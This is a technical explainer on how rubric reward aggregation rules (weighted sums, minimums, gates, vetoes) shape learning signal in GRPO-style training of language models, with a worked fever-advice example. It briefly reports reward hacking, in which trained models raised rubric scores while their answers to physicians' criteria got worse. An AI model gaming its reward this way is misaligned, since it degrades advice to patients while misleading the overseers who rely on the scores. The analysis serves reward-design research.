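# Sparse and vanishing learning signal under minimum, gating and veto reward rules

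## From several criterion scores to one reward and one update

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, a grader gives each one a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that responses like the higher-scoring ones become more probable. In mathematics or programming, a single check can determine the reward. Medical advice has no such check, so designers use a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a second language model (the judge) scores one at a time, either pass/fail or on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for every prompt, each labeled Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (a mistake to avoid).

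Training needs one number per response, so the criterion scores must be combined into a single reward. The formula that combines them is the aggregation rule, usually a weighted sum. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, still describe linear aggregation as the default.

### Compensation

A weighted sum lets a response make up for failing one criterion by scoring well on others. This is harmless or even desirable for most criteria, but not for a critical criterion, one whose failure makes the response unacceptable whatever its other merits. With equal weights, a correct decision to send a patient to hospital adds as much reward as a reminder to drink water. The reminder is far easier to produce, so maximising the sum gives the model no incentive to work on the decision.

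*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures the damage in medical consultation. Training the small model Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum raised its score on the kind of rubric it trained on from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate physician-written criteria, which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A language model, not clinicians, scored the answers on both sets. The incentive was visible before training, when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, while naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3. A paraphrase that kept the meaning changed the reward by about one point, roughly as much as deleting the key recommendation did.

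Summing the criterion scores seems to explain only part of this problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar reversal, in which judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts and judges without it preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. It attributes the reversal to rubrics that omit important faults, which no aggregation rule can penalise. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept the wording of the criteria fixed and changed only the aggregation, so that groups of criteria had to be satisfied together. This recovered 8.9 of the 28 lost points, which suggests that the aggregation rule accounts for perhaps a third of the problem in that setting.

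### Six aggregation rules

An invented rubric for a parent's question about a feverish baby has five criteria. The response should use plain language, mention fluids, explain how to take a temperature, ask the child's age and, critically, say clearly when to seek urgent care. The five scores are $s_1,\dots,s_5$, and their weights $w_1,\dots,w_5$ add up to 1, here 0.2 each. A score of 0.5 or more counts as a pass.

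Response A is polished but vague about urgent care, with scores of 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.2. Response B is plain and gets the urgent care part right, with scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8.

| Aggregation rule | Reward | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $\sum_i w_i s_i$ | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | $\min_i s_i$ | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Product | $\prod_i s_i$ | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Hard gate | $\sum_i w_i s_i$ if $s_5 \ge 0.5$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
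| Veto | 0 if a forbidden feature appears, otherwise $\sum_i w_i s_i$ | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| All-or-nothing | 1 if every $s_i \ge 0.5$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |

The product ranks A above B because A's four high scores more than make up for its 0.2. Any zero score makes the product zero, but high scores can compensate for low scores above zero, so the product is less strict than the minimum, though people often group the two together. The veto also ranks A above B, because A's fault is an omission and a veto acts only on something present in the response, such as a dangerous dose. If A also contained the forbidden feature, its reward would drop to 0.

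Now suppose that the judge returns only pass or fail, so A becomes (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) and B becomes (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The minimum, the product and the all-or-nothing reward are then the same function, because each equals 1 when every entry is 1 and 0 otherwise. Replacing one with another does not change the reward.

Pass/fail scores also lose information before any strict rule applies. Fan and colleagues ranked candidate responses by their average score across criteria, with Mistral-7B as the judge. In one dataset, raw continuous scores put 75.3% of the candidate groups in entirely correct order, compared with 31.4% for pass/fail scores. Fan and colleagues attribute many ties to this kind of thresholding, and the learning signal disappears when responses tie.

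Real systems mix these rules. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer questions about images, with a reward that is half a final-answer check and half a weighted sum of rubric items. One confirmed Pitfall violation, typically a common hallucination or reasoning trap, vetoes both halves. A judge call that crashes does not count as a confirmed violation, which is sensible when one verdict can cancel the whole reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, by contrast, avoiding a Pitfall simply adds 0.9 to the sum. The veto in *V-Rubrics* does not extend to Essential items, although the instructions for writing its rubrics define such an item as "the validity floor of the response". A response that fails one loses only that item's share of the weighted sum.

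OpenEnv's *Rubrics*, the documentation of a software library for building training environments, describes a ready-made hard gate called Gate. It returns 0 if a score is below a set threshold and returns the score unchanged otherwise. If the score is the fraction of software tests passed and the threshold is 0.5, a program that passes 49% of its tests earns 0 and one that passes half earns 0.5.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a weighted sum by a mask, which is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if two or more of them are only partly satisfied, and 1 otherwise. *RUBAS* (2026), a rubric method for agent safety, gives a penalty score only to the dimension that contains the violated strict criterion. It then takes a weighted average of the dimensions, so good scores in other dimensions can still offset the penalty.

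### From rewards to an update

The standard way to learn from such rewards is a policy gradient ("policy" being the usual word for the model that chooses the responses). Sample a response, look at its reward, and change the model's parameters in the direction that makes this response more probable if the reward was good, or less probable if it was bad. The size of the step depends on how good or bad. As a formula, the average direction is

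$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big],$$

where $J$ is the expected reward, $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to response $y$, and $r(y)$ is the reward. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes $y$ more probable. The baseline $b$ says what counts as good. Any number that does not depend on $y$ will do, because subtracting it leaves the average unchanged and only reduces the noise.

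Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced, gets its baseline from the samples themselves. For each prompt it draws a group of $G$ responses and compares them with one another. The weight on response $i$ is its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The update makes a response more probable if its reward is above its group's average and less probable if it is below. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) stresses that every token (word or word fragment) of a response gets the same advantage, so the update pushes the probabilities of the sentence that earned the reward and the filler around it in the same direction. Full implementations also limit the step size and often penalize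 drift from a reference model.

Dividing by the standard deviation is contested. In a group of eight pass/fail rewards with a single success, the success has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure −0.38; with four successes, the advantages are +1 and −1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls the resulting unequal weighting of questions a difficulty bias, and its variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division. *What Broke & Why* (2026) goes further and claims that groups with nearly uniform rewards get larger advantages than evenly split ones. This is true of the lone success, but the average absolute advantage across the group is smaller in the lopsided case, 0.66 against 1. The division narrows the relative gap between the two groups, whose averages would otherwise be 0.22 and 0.5.

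Neither formula includes a derivative of the reward. The derivative applies to the model's log-probabilities, and $r$ enters as a plain number, which is why a compiler or a human grader can supply it. The kink in a minimum and the jump in a gate are therefore not obstacles in themselves, unlike a flat or jagged loss function in ordinary neural-network training, where the slope of the loss drives the update. Two aggregation rules that assign the same eight numbers to the same eight responses produce the same update, however different their slopes. Adding 0.3 to every reward in a group does not change the update. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing through its rewards, whether the common value is 0 or 0.8. The less the rewards spread, the weaker the learning signal before any rescaling. A smoother rule helps only if it gives different rewards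 to responses that used to tie.

### The pass margin

A rule forbids compensation if its pass margin is positive. The pass margin is the lowest reward of a response that passes all critical criteria, minus the highest reward of a response that fails any of them. When it is positive, high scores on other criteria cannot raise a response that fails a critical criterion above one that passes them all.

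For a weighted sum of pass/fail scores whose weights sum to 1, with one critical criterion of weight $w_c$, the worst acceptable response passes only that criterion and earns $w_c$. The best unacceptable response passes everything else and earns $1-w_c$. The margin between them is $2w_c-1$, which is −0.6 with five equal weights. It is positive only when the critical criterion outweighs all the others combined. With three equally weighted critical criteria, each needs more than a quarter of the total weight. Ordinary weights fall far short of this. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, an Essential item has weight 1.0 and an Important one 0.7, so two Important items outweigh an Essential one. A criterion's effective weight also depends on the judge. Fan and colleagues show that a criterion's effect on the expected reward is its assigned weight times the gap between the judge's average scores for responses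 that satisfy it and responses that do not. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tried a reweighted rubric, the score on the physicians' criteria stayed low, at 25.3.

A hard gate in front of the same sum gives a reward of 0 to every response that fails the critical criterion. The worst acceptable response still earns 0.2 for passing that criterion, so the margin is +0.2. OpenEnv's Gate with a threshold of 0.5 has a margin of 0.5, if reaching the threshold counts as passing.

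However, a gate's effect depends on where it is placed. An example in the same documentation puts a compilation gate inside a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.2 alongside 0.5 for tests and 0.3 for style. By the formula alone, code that fails to compile could still score 0.8. In practice, it passes no tests and scores at most 0.3, while code that compiles scores at least 0.38. The remaining margin of 0.08 exists because code must compile to pass tests, not because of the gate.

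A gate multiplied by a separate quality score guarantees little separation between responses that pass and responses that fail. If the quality score covers only the non-critical criteria, an acceptable but clumsy response may earn only 0.02 more than a failure. Suppose six responses in a group fail the gate and earn 0, the clumsy one earns 0.02, and an excellent one earns 0.9. The average is 0.115, so the clumsy response has a negative advantage, and training pushes it down almost as hard as each of the six failures, although it passed the gate. Yu and colleagues partly avoid this because their essential criteria also count in the sum to which the mask is applied. With a single essential criterion, a response that passes the mask keeps at least half of that criterion's weight.

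The minimum over all five pass/fail criteria has a margin of 0. A response that handles urgent care correctly but doesn't mention fluids earns 0, the same as one that gets the urgent part wrong. Including a criterion in a minimum makes it critical in effect, even if the designer doesn't consider it critical.

### A running example

In this example, the five pass/fail criteria of the fever rubric have assumed pass rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1. The last criterion is the critical one, and training samples responses in groups of eight. Under the equal-weight sum, the average reward is 0.62, which makes the model appear to be doing well even though it passes the critical criterion only one time in ten. If the criteria pass independently, the joint pass rate, the probability that one response passes all five, is the product of the five rates, which is 0.030, or about one response in 33.

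In theory, the all-or-nothing reward creates the right incentive. Under the weighted sum, raising any criterion's pass rate increases the expected reward by 0.2 times the gain. Under all-or-nothing, the multiplier is the product of the other four pass rates, which is 0.302 for the critical criterion and 0.034 for the easiest one. The same gain in pass rate therefore increases the expected reward about nine times as much for the critical criterion as for the easiest.

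But that is an expectation over all possible responses, and an update uses only eight. Suppose all eight fail the critical criterion and pass 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 of the other four criteria. The weighted sum gives rewards from 0.4 to 0.8, with an average of 0.6. The two responses at 0.8 become more probable and the two at 0.4 less probable, so the model improves slightly on the four criteria it already mostly passes. Under the gate, all eight rewards are 0, so all eight advantages are also 0.

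## How hard gates and vetoes leave whole groups without signal

How often all eight responses in a group score zero depends on the group size and on each response's chance of earning any reward. Under a strict rule, that chance is often much lower than the individual pass rates suggest.

### The joint pass rate

The fever rubric's joint pass rate, $p$, is only 0.030 if its five criteria pass independently. The critical criterion lowers the rate most, to 0.1, and the other four, which the model passes between 60% and 90% of the time, lower it further to 0.03. A long rubric can also have a low joint pass rate without any hard criterion. Twenty independent criteria with a pass rate of 0.9 each have a joint pass rate of 0.12, and at 0.8 each the joint rate is 0.012.

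Real criteria are only roughly independent. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models writing tasks with 1 to 12 constraints, such as an exact number of sentences or a forbidden letter, and checked the results with fixed rules instead of a judge. With eight constraints, the models satisfied about 41% of the individual constraints but met all eight in 5.7% of cases. The average correlation between failures on two different constraints was 0.067. The main exceptions were constraints that depend on the same feature of the text, such as the number of sentences, because one error there fails all of them.

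Even so, 5.7% is far above $0.41^8$, which is less than 0.1%. One likely reason is that the 41% averages over strong and weak models, and the strong ones account for most of the joint passes. Models also differ in how their failures cluster, so two models with similar pass rates on single criteria can have very different joint pass rates. Across all the prompts, Llama 3.1 405B satisfied 46.4% of the constraints but only 12.4% of the complete sets, while Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied 42.1% of the constraints and 39.4% of the complete sets.

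For the fever rubric, the joint rate cannot exceed 0.1, because a response that passes everything must pass the critical criterion. It reaches 0.1 if every response that gets urgent care right also gets the rest right, which is plausible if some responses are more careful than others. *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark in which teams of models must work out how to communicate to cut the right wires, shows this kind of correlation. Teams succeeded 79% of the time when the task required one cut. If cuts were independent, teams would succeed 31% of the time when the task required five, but they succeeded 52% of the time, apparently because a team that has managed one cut can reuse its method. The joint rate can also fall below 0.03. If the model gives clear urgent-care advice only when it uses clinical jargon, every such response fails the plain-language criterion and the joint rate is 0.

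### The share of informative groups

A group of pass/fail rewards is informative if at least one response passes and at least one fails. All $G$ responses pass with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, so, as *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) also derives, the chance of an informative group is

$$P(\text{informative}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

With $p=0.030$ and $G=8$, the all-pass term is negligible and the all-fail term is 0.78, so 22% of groups have signal. Solving $1-(1-p)^n=0.9$ gives the number of samples $n$ needed for a 90% chance of at least one pass.

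| Joint pass rate | Informative, $G=8$ | Informative, $G=64$ | Samples for a 90% chance of one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the five criteria, fully correlated) | 57% | 99.9% | 22 |
| 0.030 (the five criteria, independent) | 22% | 86% | 75 |
| 0.012 (twenty independent criteria at 0.8) | 9% | 52% | 199 |

Groups lose their signal mostly when the pass rate is close to 0 or 1. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that at least 83.2% of groups are informative at any pass rate between 0.2 and 0.8. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a model whose pass rate fell to 0.02 during training, at which point about 85% of its groups of eight would carry no gradient. At that group size, most groups carry no gradient once the pass rate is below about 0.08.

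Fixing the problem with larger groups takes more sampling than the table suggests. Going from 8 to 64 responses per prompt means generating eight times as many responses, and the model still passes about 30 times per thousand. One group of 64 contains about two passes on average, the same as eight groups of 8 combined. The larger group mainly gives each pass more failures to compare with.

At a pass rate of 0.03, about 90% of the informative groups of eight contain exactly one pass. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that the update then depends on a single successful response, with no other success to average out its peculiarities. If that response happens to open with an apology, the update makes the apology more probable too.

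These figures are for the all-or-nothing reward. The hard gate in the running example depends only on the critical criterion, which has a pass rate of 0.1, so about 57% of groups are informative. No aggregation rule can provide signal about urgent care from pass/fail scores in more groups than that, because in the other 43% all eight responses fail the critical criterion. A weighted sum would make nearly every group informative, but in those 43% the model could learn only about the other four criteria.

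If a share $v$ of responses contain the forbidden feature, a veto rejects every response in a group of $G$ with probability $v^G$. In a group of eight, this will almost never happen for a dangerous dose that appears in one response in 20. A feature that appears in half of all responses gets only 0.4% of groups entirely vetoed, but one that appears in 90% gets 43% entirely vetoed. Vetoes therefore leave many groups without signal only when the fault is habitual.

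Applying the formula to the average pass rate across prompts underestimates the share of silent groups. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) logged 800 groups of four in a training run. With an average pass rate of 0.25, the formula gives 32% silent groups, but 69% were silent (55% all-fail and 14.5% all-pass). The model could solve some prompts reliably and others never, with few in between. In the fever example, if one prompt in ten had a joint pass rate of 0.30 and the rest had 0, the average would still be 0.03, but only about 9% of groups of eight would be informative instead of 22%.

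### What an all-fail group contributes to the update

When all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero, whatever the shared value. Replacing a veto's floor of 0 with −10 therefore adds no learning signal to a group in which every response fails. The standard deviation is also zero, so the normalized advantage becomes 0/0. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual convention of setting it to zero.

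Only one term of the full GRPO gradient can survive. In the form that Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, use, the gradient is a sum of terms multiplied by the advantages, minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. For an all-fail group it reduces to

$$\nabla_\theta J = -\beta\,\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the price of that movement. If $\beta$ is positive, the group pulls the model back towards its starting point. In the running example, every group exerts this pull and only 22% also push towards a higher reward. Many recent systems drop the penalty. Both Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, and Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend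 Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, set $\beta$ to 0. An all-fail group then uses up eight generations and leaves the model exactly as it was.

When every response in a group fails, the advantages are exactly zero because the baseline is the group's own average. REINFORCE++, a related algorithm that Phan and colleagues also describe, compares each reward with the average of the whole batch, so failures get a negative advantage even if everything else in their group failed. Zhang and colleagues replace the average of an all-fail group with a cautious estimate of the pass rate, $(0+1)/(8+2)=0.1$ for eight failures. Either change makes the update nonzero, but all eight responses get the same negative advantage, including the one that nearly passed, so the update still doesn't distinguish better failures from worse ones.

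### Small reward spread, small gradient

Bad luck in sampling explains only part of the loss. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the expected gradient for a prompt is small whenever the reward varies little across the model's possible responses. For rewards between −1 and 1, their theorem is

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma(x;\theta)\,\operatorname{std}[r(x,y)]^{2/3}.$$

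$V(x;\theta)$ is the expected reward for prompt $x$, and $L$ is the length of the response in tokens. $\gamma$ measures how strongly a small change in the parameters can move the model's raw scores for the next token. The standard deviation is taken over all the responses the model could give, weighted by their probabilities. The bound does not depend on the average reward, so learning stalls as much on a prompt where almost every response earns 0.6 as on one where almost every response earns 0.

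The exponent comes from balancing two bounds. Responses whose reward is within $c$ of the average contribute at most in proportion to $c$. Responses further away can contribute more, but Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity falls far from its mean, caps their total probability at $\operatorname{std}^2/c^2$. Choosing $c=\operatorname{std}^{2/3}$ makes both bounds proportional to $\operatorname{std}^{2/3}$.

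Unlimited sampling does not help, because the theorem is about the expected gradient, which is what an infinite number of samples would converge to. For pass/fail rewards, the policy-gradient formula can be rearranged to show this exactly:

$$\nabla_\theta p = p(1-p)\,\big(\bar g_{\text{pass}}-\bar g_{\text{fail}}\big),$$

where $\bar g_{\text{pass}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{fail}}$ are the average directions that make passing and failing responses more probable. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a pass rate of one half and 0.029 at a pass rate of 0.03. Sampling a million responses gives a very accurate estimate of a gradient that is still only about 12% as large, if the two directions differ by a similar amount in both cases. The signal therefore shrinks with the square of the standard deviation, faster than the theorem guarantees. As a numerical estimate the theorem is loose, since $L$ alone can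 be in the hundreds. It is useful because it covers rewards of any shape, including gates multiplied by quality scores.

Adam, the usual optimizer for this kind of training, rescales the gradient so that the steps do not become tiny. But it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt with little reward spread still contributes almost nothing compared with the other prompts, as Razin and colleagues explain. If every prompt has an equally weak signal, Adam can enlarge the step, but it also enlarges the sampling noise.

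GRPO's division by the standard deviation acts on each prompt separately, but it helps little when groups are small. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, after the division, the size of a pass/fail group's update still scales with the group's standard deviation, which is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ for $k$ passes in a group of $G$. Averaged over random groups of eight, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.03 gets 16% of the signal of a prompt at 0.5, compared with 12% without the division. The gain is small because most groups of eight at that pass rate contain no pass, so there is nothing to rescale. Very large groups would raise the 16% to 34%.

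Razin and colleagues tested their theory on GPT-2 and T5-base, which are now mainly of historical interest. They used GRUE, a set of seven text-generation tasks, and trained with PPO, an older policy-gradient algorithm to which their result also applies. In three of the seven datasets, many prompts had a low average reward and almost no spread, often because the pretrained model continued the text of the prompt instead of doing the task. On the question-answering dataset NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial spread and the change in its reward during training was 0.48, compared with 0.05 for supervised training on reference answers.

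Poor sampling could also explain that result, so they built small classification tasks in which they could compute the expected gradient exactly by checking the reward of every label. For some examples, pretraining had not included the label that would later earn the reward. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training did so quickly. Tuning didn't help on NarrativeQA either, where the default settings reached a training reward of 0.101 and none of nine variations in learning rate, temperature or entropy bonus (a reward for varied output) got above 0.080. A supervised warm start raised the reward to 0.537.

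Current instruction-tuned models rarely ignore the task entirely, so one cause of the flat rewards in 2023 has probably become less common. Razin and colleagues also name a second cause, trying to reverse something the model already does. This applies directly to critical criteria and vetoes, because designers often add them to correct a model's bad habit.

### Measurements from recent training runs

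Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, measured the share of informative groups before any training. They wanted to train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to rewrite search queries. The untrained model wrote eight rewrites for each question, and a fixed search engine returned ten passages for each rewrite. Every candidate reward scored the same passages, so the differences between the rewards came only from the scoring.

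The share of informative groups was 6.5% with a binary reward for finding an answer, 17.5% with a stepped reward based on a single retrieval metric, and 41.4% with a finer reward that combined the rank of the answer passages with checks on the wording of the rewrite.

Bansal and colleagues report that all eight rewrites earned zero under the binary reward in only 18.34% of groups. If that figure comes from the same setup as the 6.5%, about another 75% of groups gave no signal because every rewrite succeeded, so the 6.5% is not evidence that most prompts were hopeless. This is plausible because the search engine finds an answer in its top ten results for 83% of the questions without any rewriting. *PAPO* (2026) reports the same effect developing over time, with the share of responses with zero advantage rising from about 40% to 69% as its 7-billion-parameter model improved. A high share of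 groups without signal can mean that a task is too hard or that the model has mastered it, and only the first is a problem with strict rules.

More signal was also not enough to improve retrieval. After training on the reward with 41.4% informative groups, the model's rewrites put an answer in the top three results for 71.94% of questions, compared with 71.91% for the original questions. In the top ten, the rewrites did slightly worse. The extra signal still helped somewhat, because training on the binary reward had lowered the top-three figure to 67.96%. Adding a rubric based on expert judgments raised the figure to as much as 74.00%, but the share of informative groups rose only to about 44%, so the gain seems to have come from what the rubric rewarded.

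*ARBOR* (2026) reports separately on all-fail groups, which matter more for gates. In its training of search agents, adding rubric scores to the outcome reward cut the number of all-fail groups whose rewards were all identical by 54% to 61%. The rest still gave no learning signal.

Zhang and colleagues also found that more than 35% of prompts were all-fail, meaning they had no correct response, in training runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. To keep the same number of useful prompts per update, a run must multiply the number of prompts it samples by 1 / (1 − the all-fail share). That factor is about 1.5 at 35% and 4.6 at the running example's 78%.

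They then compared a stronger and a weaker version of GRPO at a series of checkpoints. The share of all-fail prompts had a strong correlation, −0.86, with a version's test score relative to the better of the two. This does not show that groups without signal cause poor performance. A weaker model fails more prompts, so the share of all-fail prompts would track test scores even if those groups did no harm. Testing for a causal effect would take an experiment that changes only the number of groups without signal.

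### Silence as an automatic curriculum

Some researchers consider this lack of signal useful. Mishra and colleagues derive the zero gradient for groups with uniform rewards, then call GRPO "a natural curriculum" because it concentrates on prompts at the edge of the model's ability. A prompt on which every sample fails uses some compute but does not push the model in a wrong direction, and the model may be able to solve it after learning from easier prompts.

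Kim and colleagues provide some evidence for this view. They describe prompts as moving from unsolved to mixed results to solved. Their method tries a few responses on each prompt, postpones prompts that look too hard, and uses the rest of the budget on those with mixed results. On mathematics, it matched ordinary GRPO's best accuracy with 1.5 to 1.9 times fewer responses when the budget was ample, and 1.0 to 1.4 times fewer when it was tight. Postponing the hard prompts did no visible harm in those experiments. Hu and colleagues object to filters that drop all-fail prompts because such filters discard the hardest problems, which they consider the most valuable for learning.

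The curriculum works only if the training set contains easier prompts that teach the skills the harder ones require. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a graph-search task on which the starting model never produced a correct answer. Training stalled, even with methods that used denser rewards, diversity incentives or finer credit assignment. Adding easier versions of the task let the model learn without any change to the algorithm. Easier prompts do not always help. In a simulation by Phan and colleagues, ordinary GRPO quickly learned the easy problems but made no progress on the hard ones.

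Critical criteria often fail this condition. Mathematics problems differ widely in difficulty, so a large collection usually includes some that the model solves half the time. But a habit such as vagueness about urgent care can be just as strong on a simple question as on a complicated one. If the pass rate is near 0.03 on every prompt, the model has no easier prompts to learn from first, so postponing the hard ones would delay them indefinitely. In one setting, the method of Kim and colleagues samples 16 trial responses to each prompt and postpones the prompt if fewer than two pass. Applied to the fever rubric with an all-or-nothing reward, that filter would postpone about 92% of the prompts in the first round. The model would learn little from the remaining 8%, so the next round would postpone nearly as many.

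## How a minimum rule hides progress on all but the worst criterion

With pass/fail scores, a strict rule gives many groups no learning signal because all their responses get the same reward. Scores from 0 to 1 make ties less likely. If a judge can give the urgent-care advice 0.15 or 0.2 instead of a fail, eight responses will usually have different lowest scores, and therefore different rewards under the minimum rule. The group then provides a learning signal, but the differences in reward reflect only each response's lowest score.

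### Shadowing

Suppose three responses have the scores (0.2, 0.9, 0.9), (0.2, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.21, 0.3, 0.3), where the first score is for urgent care. Under the minimum rule, the first two tie at 0.2, although the first is far better on two criteria and worse on none. The third gets 0.21. In a GRPO group of these three, dividing by the standard deviation turns that lead of 0.01 into an advantage of +1.41 for the third response and −0.71 for each of the others. The update makes the best all-round response less probable, with the same negative advantage as the worst one. Under an equal-weight sum, the first response would get the +1.41.

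*On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) studies robot tasks written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "visit both regions every four seconds". A robustness metric scores how well a movement satisfies the requirements, and the traditional metric takes the lowest of the individual scores. Improving any score except the lowest therefore does not change the metric. Varnai and Dimarogonas call this the shadowing problem.

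Shadowing is most severe when all the scores are equal. If five criteria all score 0.5, raising four of them to 1 leaves the reward at 0.5. Varnai and Dimarogonas call a rule shadow-lifting if, starting from equal scores, an increase in any one of them raises the overall score, and they prove that this property conflicts with other properties a designer might want. *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination from CaTL+ Specifications* (2022), which deals with teams of robots, calls the same problem masking.

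Some current systems apply the minimum to a smaller part of the reward. *MetaRubric* (2026) takes the lowest of three assessments of each criterion, then computes a weighted sum across criteria. This hides progress on a criterion's other two assessments, but not progress on other criteria. However, it also lets high scores on some criteria offset low scores on others in the sum, which the method then caps and multiplies by a quality factor.

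### Two meanings of "no gradient"

The claim that a minimum gives "no gradient" to most criteria is literally true when training differentiates through the reward. This happens in work on differentiable logic, where researchers turn a logical rule into part of a neural network's loss function and compute its slope with respect to the network's outputs. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, give the derivative of the minimum as

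$$\frac{\partial \min(s_1,\dots,s_n)}{\partial s_i} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s_i \text{ is the lowest score}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The minimum is a single-passing function, meaning that at most one of its inputs gets a learning signal. Any composition of single-passing functions is provably single-passing too, so nesting minimums does not spread the signal to more inputs. The program still has to compute every input to find the one that gets the signal.

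With GRPO and similar algorithms, "no gradient" means that the ranking of samples carries less information about each criterion. These algorithms compare samples and never differentiate the reward, so a derivative of zero does no harm by itself. If five scores are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the correlation between the reward and any one score is 0.29 under the minimum and 0.45 under the average. The minimum does not necessarily shrink the spread of rewards. In this example, its standard deviation is 0.14, slightly more than the 0.13 of the average.

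Still, sampling softens the minimum, because different responses have different worst criteria. Suppose the model improves slightly on criterion $i$, so that its score rises by a small amount $\delta$ in every response. If exact ties are rare, the expected reward changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\delta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min(s_1,\dots,s_i+\delta,\dots,s_n)\big]\Big|_{\delta=0} = P(s_i \text{ is the lowest score}).$$

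For small changes, the minimum behaves on average like a weighted sum in which each criterion's weight is the share of responses where it is the worst. If five criteria are each worst equally often, each gets a weight of 0.2. If urgent care is worst in 90% of responses, it gets a weight of 0.9 and the other four share the remaining 0.1. As urgent care improves, weight shifts to whichever criteria are now worst.

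A criterion can change even when its weight is near zero. Every token of a response gets the same advantage, so the update also reinforces whatever else the winning response contains. The plain language and the advice on fluids could get much worse before either became the worst criterion and began to lower the reward. In the example above, moving from (0.2, 0.9, 0.9) to (0.21, 0.3, 0.3) counts as progress.

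There is some evidence that shadowing hampers even optimizers that don't use derivatives. In *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization*, Dhonthi, Schillinger and colleagues (2021) had a simulated robot arm visit three regions within set time windows, and tuned its movements with two optimizers that use only the final score of each attempt. With the plain minimum, 12.7% of attempts met all the constraints under one optimizer and 1.7% under the other. Dhonthi and colleagues list three alternative metrics as shadow-lifting. Two of these did better than the minimum with both optimizers, reaching 20% and 27% with the first. The third did worse with both, so removing shadowing was not enough to make a metric work.

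### Coarse scales, mixed lessons and noisy graders

Judges rarely use the whole range from 0 to 1, and many give whole-number marks from 1 to 5, so the minimum can take only five values. If five criteria are marked independently and each mark is equally likely, two responses have the same minimum 52% of the time but the same total only about 9% of the time. Most of these ties are at a minimum of 1, because a response with a 1 on one criterion gets the same minimum as a response with a 1 on all five. If the judge gives 90% of responses a 1 for urgent care, all eight responses tie in at least 43% of groups of eight, as they did under the hard gate.

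Sums also produce uninformative ties. According to *SAW* (2026), the work that introduced GDPO, a variant of GRPO, found that different combinations of rewards collapse into identical advantages when GRPO normalizes their sum. GDPO instead normalizes each reward separately before adding them. Under a minimum, two responses tie whenever their lowest scores match, even if their totals differ.

When the worst criterion varies within a group, the minimum rule compares responses by their scores on different criteria. Suppose three responses score 0.8 on everything except one criterion each: urgent care at 0.3 in the first, plain language at 0.4 in the second and fluids at 0.5 in the third. The third response gets the highest reward, with an advantage of +1.22, so the update makes its advice on fluids more probable even though it is the worst in the group. Over many groups these errors should largely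 cancel out, but they add noise to each update.

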